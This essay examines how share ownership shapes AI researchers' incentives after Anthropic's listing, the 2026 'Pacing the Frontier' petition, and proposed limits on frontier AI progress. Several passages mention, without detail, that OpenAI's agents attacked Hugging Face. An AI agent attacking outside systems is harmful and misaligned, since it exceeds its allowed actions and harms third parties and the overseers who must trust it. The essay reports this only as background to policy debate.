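Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on November 19, their first day of trading, and at $81.91 on November 24, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). In three trading days, an employee with the average holding lost about $8 million on paper, a fall of 16%, which is bigger than the one in the example. People who get used to such swings may worry less about what a delayed model would do to the price. They may also start to check it every morning, which they could not do while Anthropic was private.

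While OpenAI was still private, its staff turned shares into cash through arranged sales. In October 2025, current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of stock at a $500 billion valuation. Anthropic held a sale of similar size in February 2026. Because of such sales, hundreds of researchers could probably resign without financial hardship. That should strengthen their labour leverage by making their threats to leave more believable. Companies may respond by granting new unvested shares, so that even rich employees always have something to lose by leaving.

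### Pledges and gifts

Anthropic's seven founders have each promised to give away 80% of their shares. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, values the pledges at $112 billion at the listing price. The company describes them as voluntary and revocable, and they are not legally binding. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, adds that the filing does not specify the timing or the recipients.

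If the founders keep the promise, a fall in the share price will reduce their own wealth much less. Each holds about $20 billion of stock, so a 10% fall would take $1.6 billion from future donations and $400 million from the founder's own wealth. But a founder who wants to cure diseases or reduce poverty may mind losing the $1.6 billion more than the $400 million. Promising shares to charity replaces a selfish reason to want a high price with an unselfish one, which may be harder to resist because the founder doesn't have to feel greedy about it.

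Giving the shares away would go further towards answering critics of share pay. Sataua explains that a founder who keeps 2% of the shares held at the listing stays in the group that controls 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A founder could give the other 98% to charities that sold them at once, and still have a vote on those matters with far less money at stake. So far, the founders have sold little. Novaknown reports that each sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering for about $280 million, which is around 1.4% of an average founder's stake. No other existing owners sold shares in the offering.

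Ordinary employees can also give shares away, and Anthropic adds up to three times as much to some of their gifts, according to Canelakes. This makes giving very attractive, but it also means the charity loses more if the share price falls. If an employee promises $10 million of shares and the company adds $30 million, a 10% fall in the price costs the charity $4 million instead of $1 million. An employee who cares about the charity therefore has four times as much reason to want the share price to stay high.

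Pollard cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended donations. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose writing influences many donors in technology, called this money a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity to reduce extreme poverty. Some of it will probably pay for AI safety research or for campaigns to regulate the companies it came from. A charity that depends on gifts of Anthropic stock could then share the conflict of interest, unless it sells the stock immediately.

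### Whether shares bind more tightly as automation nears

Researchers who expect AI to take over their job have another reason to protect the share price. If companies can buy computing power in place of researchers, as Lovely expects, researchers may lose their salaries, and their shares would then be their only remaining claim on the wealth they helped to create.

Suppose a researcher owns $10 million of shares and expects to earn $1 million a year in salary for another ten years. A 10% fall in the share price costs the researcher $1 million, or 5% of the $20 million total. If the researcher now expects the job to end after one year, the total is $11 million, and the same fall costs 9% of it. If investors expect automation to triple the company's value, the researcher's shares are worth $30 million, and a 10% fall costs $3 million. On these numbers, researchers have the most to lose from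 a slowdown just before automation, when a slowdown would matter most.

The argument applies only to shares that the researcher hasn't sold. Once a company is listed, staff can sell their shares and invest the money elsewhere as soon as the rules allow. By the spring of 2027, many Anthropic employees should be free to sell almost half of their shares. But anyone who believes that automation will make the company far more valuable will be reluctant to sell, so the employees who expect automation soonest may choose to stay the most exposed to the company's share price.

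Money also matters less to people who already have plenty of it. Losing $1 million out of $11 million would annoy most researchers without changing how they live. A junior employee with $500,000 of shares and no prospect of another research job could suffer more from losing $50,000. That employee also has more to fear from an early dismissal, which would stop any remaining shares from vesting. As automation approaches, people in this position have good reason to avoid trouble until their next vesting date, but a company that no longer needs them can easily dismiss them the day before.

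As automation approaches, researchers give up less by resigning. A researcher with ten years of salary ahead gives up a great deal by leaving the industry in protest, but one whose job will end next year gives up only a year's pay and any shares that would have vested. By then, the company also loses very little when a researcher resigns. Disclosures by former employees can still harm it, but owning shares can discourage them from speaking. A researcher who sells all their shares on leaving gives up any further gains from automation, but can then describe what happened inside the company without losing money if the share price falls.

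## Whether researchers want what the public wants

A researcher who has sold all their shares no longer has a financial reason to side with the company, but may still not side with the public. Some researchers want to be the first to solve a hard problem, or to find out what a superintelligence would be like. Others fear AI much more than most people do and might accept slower AI development even if it delays medical treatments. Paying researchers in cash instead of shares doesn't change any of these aims.

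Vie McCoy of OpenAI, for example, opposes stopping AI development and hopes that humans will share the galaxy with "a pantheon of artificial superintelligences". That hope has little to do with OpenAI's share price, and voters have not chosen it. But McCoy also signed the July 2026 petition calling for a way to slow AI down.

### What the petition asks for

The petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is useful evidence of what staff at frontier companies want, because people at competing companies agreed on one text. It appeared on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The signatories write that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time". But they write that each company and country is under pressure not to slow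 down alone, and that nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

The signatories don't ask anyone to slow down now, and they don't say how fast is too fast or who would decide when to use the tools. None of them promised to stop work, even conditionally. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they did not want a pause (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

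The petition's careful wording let people who disagree about much else sign it. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thinks the world may soon need an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while McCoy promises to fight a permanent pause. The petition therefore shows that the signatories all want the world to be able to slow AI down, but not that they all want a slowdown.

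Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could cause human extinction, thinks the signatories softened their message too much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes Soares's complaint that readers will take "emerging risks" to mean today's security problems, when signatories may mean the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is deliberately ambiguous but thinks this was the right way to get more signatures. He may be right, but people who want researchers to keep the public informed have reason to be disappointed.

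### Who signed, and what it cost them

More than 1,200 people had signed by July 29, the day after publication, according to Nolan, and the programmer Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), an early copy of the list saved by a GitHub user, has 1,134 names. Nearly half of those people worked at Anthropic, and almost a quarter were anonymous. The list includes a recruiter and several sales staff, so not all signatories are researchers.

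Andrew Trask compared the petition's early signatures with each company's staff count on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The other employees did not necessarily disagree. Many do unrelated jobs, and Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people. The petition shows that many leading researchers are worried, but not what the typical researcher thinks.

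The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. These leaders seem to have signed their own staff's petition both because they share the concern and because it requires very little of them.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already taken similar positions. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on June 4 Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, and that Altman said OpenAI helped shape the petition's language. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that Altman and Pachocki had also called for an international body that could slow development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition. Meta declined to comment, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

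A joint slowdown also costs each company much less than slowing down alone. Suppose two companies each earn $10 billion a year while they race. If one slows down alone, it loses $4 billion because customers move to its competitor. If both slow down, each loses only $1 billion because customers have nowhere better to go. A company that fears the race would ask for a joint limit, but so would one that mainly wants to look responsible, since asking loses it no money until the government acts.

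Companies' actions when safety conflicts with their interests are better evidence. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He gives the example of OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI made a similar complaint in April about OpenAI executives' links to Leading the Future, a political group that lobbies for industry-friendly policies. OpenAI later backed California's audit bill, so its record is mixed.

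Two signatories, Jacob Coxon and Sofia Liguori, resigned on principle within about three months of signing, although Liguori's objection was to Google's military work.

### From the petition to proposed limits

The petition's signatories wanted the government to act because no company could slow down alone. On September 3, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California turned to the companies instead, because government was too slow. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that the companies would negotiate among themselves and outsiders could verify, though they did not want it to replace legislation. Five days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected any pause, arguing that China would not pause.

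Later that month, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further than the petition by writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He proposed three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so they can check safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
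3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, the only one it could take alone. Amodei says he changed his mind because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He took his title from the petition but does not list the petition as a reason, so there is little evidence that pressure from staff persuaded him. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include "speed limits" on AI's ability to improve itself. Amodei still thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

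That month Pachocki suggested a way to define a limit, using a measure called perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

*perplexity = 1 ÷ typical probability the model gives to the correct next word*

A model has a perplexity of 10 if it gives the correct word a 10% chance on average (using the geometric average), and a perplexity of 5 if it gives the correct word a 20% chance. In practice, models predict parts of words as well as whole words. Perplexity falls as models improve. Companies would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough.

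On November 30, Altman and Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he objected to relying on perplexity. Perplexity measures a model after pretraining, before reinforcement learning teaches it to write code or solve science problems. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still make its models much more capable through reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks the limit would push companies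 to do this, and that they could easily game the measure.

Pachocki and Kaplan had both signed the petition, and four months later they were discussing how a limit might work. That is progress, though they had not agreed on a limit. Pachocki's plan would also have each company apply the limits to itself, so the public would have to trust the company's judgement unless an outsider checked it.

### What surveys show

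In AP-NORC's October 2026 poll, most American adults said AI is developing too fast. The petition doesn't show whether researchers agree, because people could sign it without thinking AI is developing too fast today. In an older survey cited in *Coordinated Pausing*, 93% of respondents thought AI companies should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Like the petition, this shows agreement about what to do under certain conditions, and the survey covered only 51 experts.

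The Pew Research Center put the same questions to both groups for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October of that year:

| View | AI experts | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI | 47% | 11% |
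| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| The government won't go far enough in regulating AI | 56% | 58% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 57% | 55% |
| Little or no confidence that companies will develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

The experts were far more optimistic about AI than the public, but about as likely to want stronger regulation and to distrust the companies building it. On these figures, most of the public would probably support a researcher who pushes for outside audits.

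The public was, however, much more likely than the experts to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and the petition doesn't mention jobs. It says society may need time to address emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Researchers who bargain only over the dangers that worry them most could therefore win everything they ask for without addressing one of the public's main fears.

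Pew's experts are an imperfect substitute for staff at frontier companies. Pew found them among the authors and speakers at AI conferences, so they include many professors and people who work on much less powerful systems. Of those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Staff at OpenAI or Anthropic may be closer to the second group, and so further from the public, but these companies also employ many people who joined because they were worried about AI. Pew also surveyed its experts two years before the attack on Hugging Face, and the signatories' comments suggest that opinions inside the companies have changed since.

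### Whether researchers can speak for the public

People who want researchers to use their power on the public's behalf usually start by pointing out that the law is slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) compares legislators to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Bores and his colleagues, who are legislators themselves, make the same complaint about government. Brookings calls researchers society's "first line of defense and its last". They see new dangers first and often know which remedies would work.

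But people can normally choose and dismiss those who act for them. Patients can change doctors and clients can change lawyers, but voters can't remove an engineer at OpenAI. A few thousand highly paid, unelected people would be deciding what is good for everyone else. Many of the people affected live outside the United States, so they also can't vote for the government that the petition's signatories are asking to act.

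Even researchers who want to follow the public have to decide what counts as its view. The polls suggest that people want slower progress, but the government they elected has rejected a pause. Elected officials have the authority to decide, though voters did not choose them mainly for their views on AI. The polls don't show what people would give up for slower progress. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to AI, so a slowdown could reduce many people's savings. It could also delay cures, and Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

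Researchers can more easily justify helping the public decide than deciding for it. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the petition, argues that democratic decisions about the pace of AI are impossible unless people know how companies train their most advanced models and use them internally. A researcher who discloses a dangerous test result, or wins access for an outside auditor, gives voters and officials information they can act on, while one who secretly slows a project that the government supports takes the decision away from them. Some cases fall in between. If staff delay a release for six months so that Congress can vote, they have still decided what happens during those six months. The delay may be justified if the release could do permanent harm, but people who would have benefited from the model lose six months of those benefits.

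Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, doubts that the industry's letters serve the public at all. Four days before the petition, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter in favour of AI models that anyone can download and modify. Scott thinks that letter and the petition, though seemingly opposed, lead to the same future, in which AI spreads through the whole economy while a few companies control the most advanced systems. Government-backed pacing could make those companies "indispensable to defining the dangers and writing the rules".

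The proposals that followed partly support this criticism. Company leaders suggested the limits and how to measure them, using data that companies rarely share. The petition would not take power away from any company. But Amodei's embedded evaluators would give outsiders some of that information. Researchers also don't just repeat their employers' positions. At least 62 people at Meta, including its chief scientist, signed the petition, while the company declined to comment on it.

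Brookings suggests that staff could elect a representative to the company's board or form a works council to advise executives. Either would give researchers a formal voice, but their representatives would answer to employees, not the public. Brookings also suggests that staff insist on consulting the people their work affects, which would at least bring in views from outside the company.

Researchers who say they act for the public could also state in advance which public decisions they would accept even if they disagreed. The petition's signatories have not done this. They want the government to help develop tools for slowing AI down, but they don't say whether they would keep working if the government chose not to use those tools.
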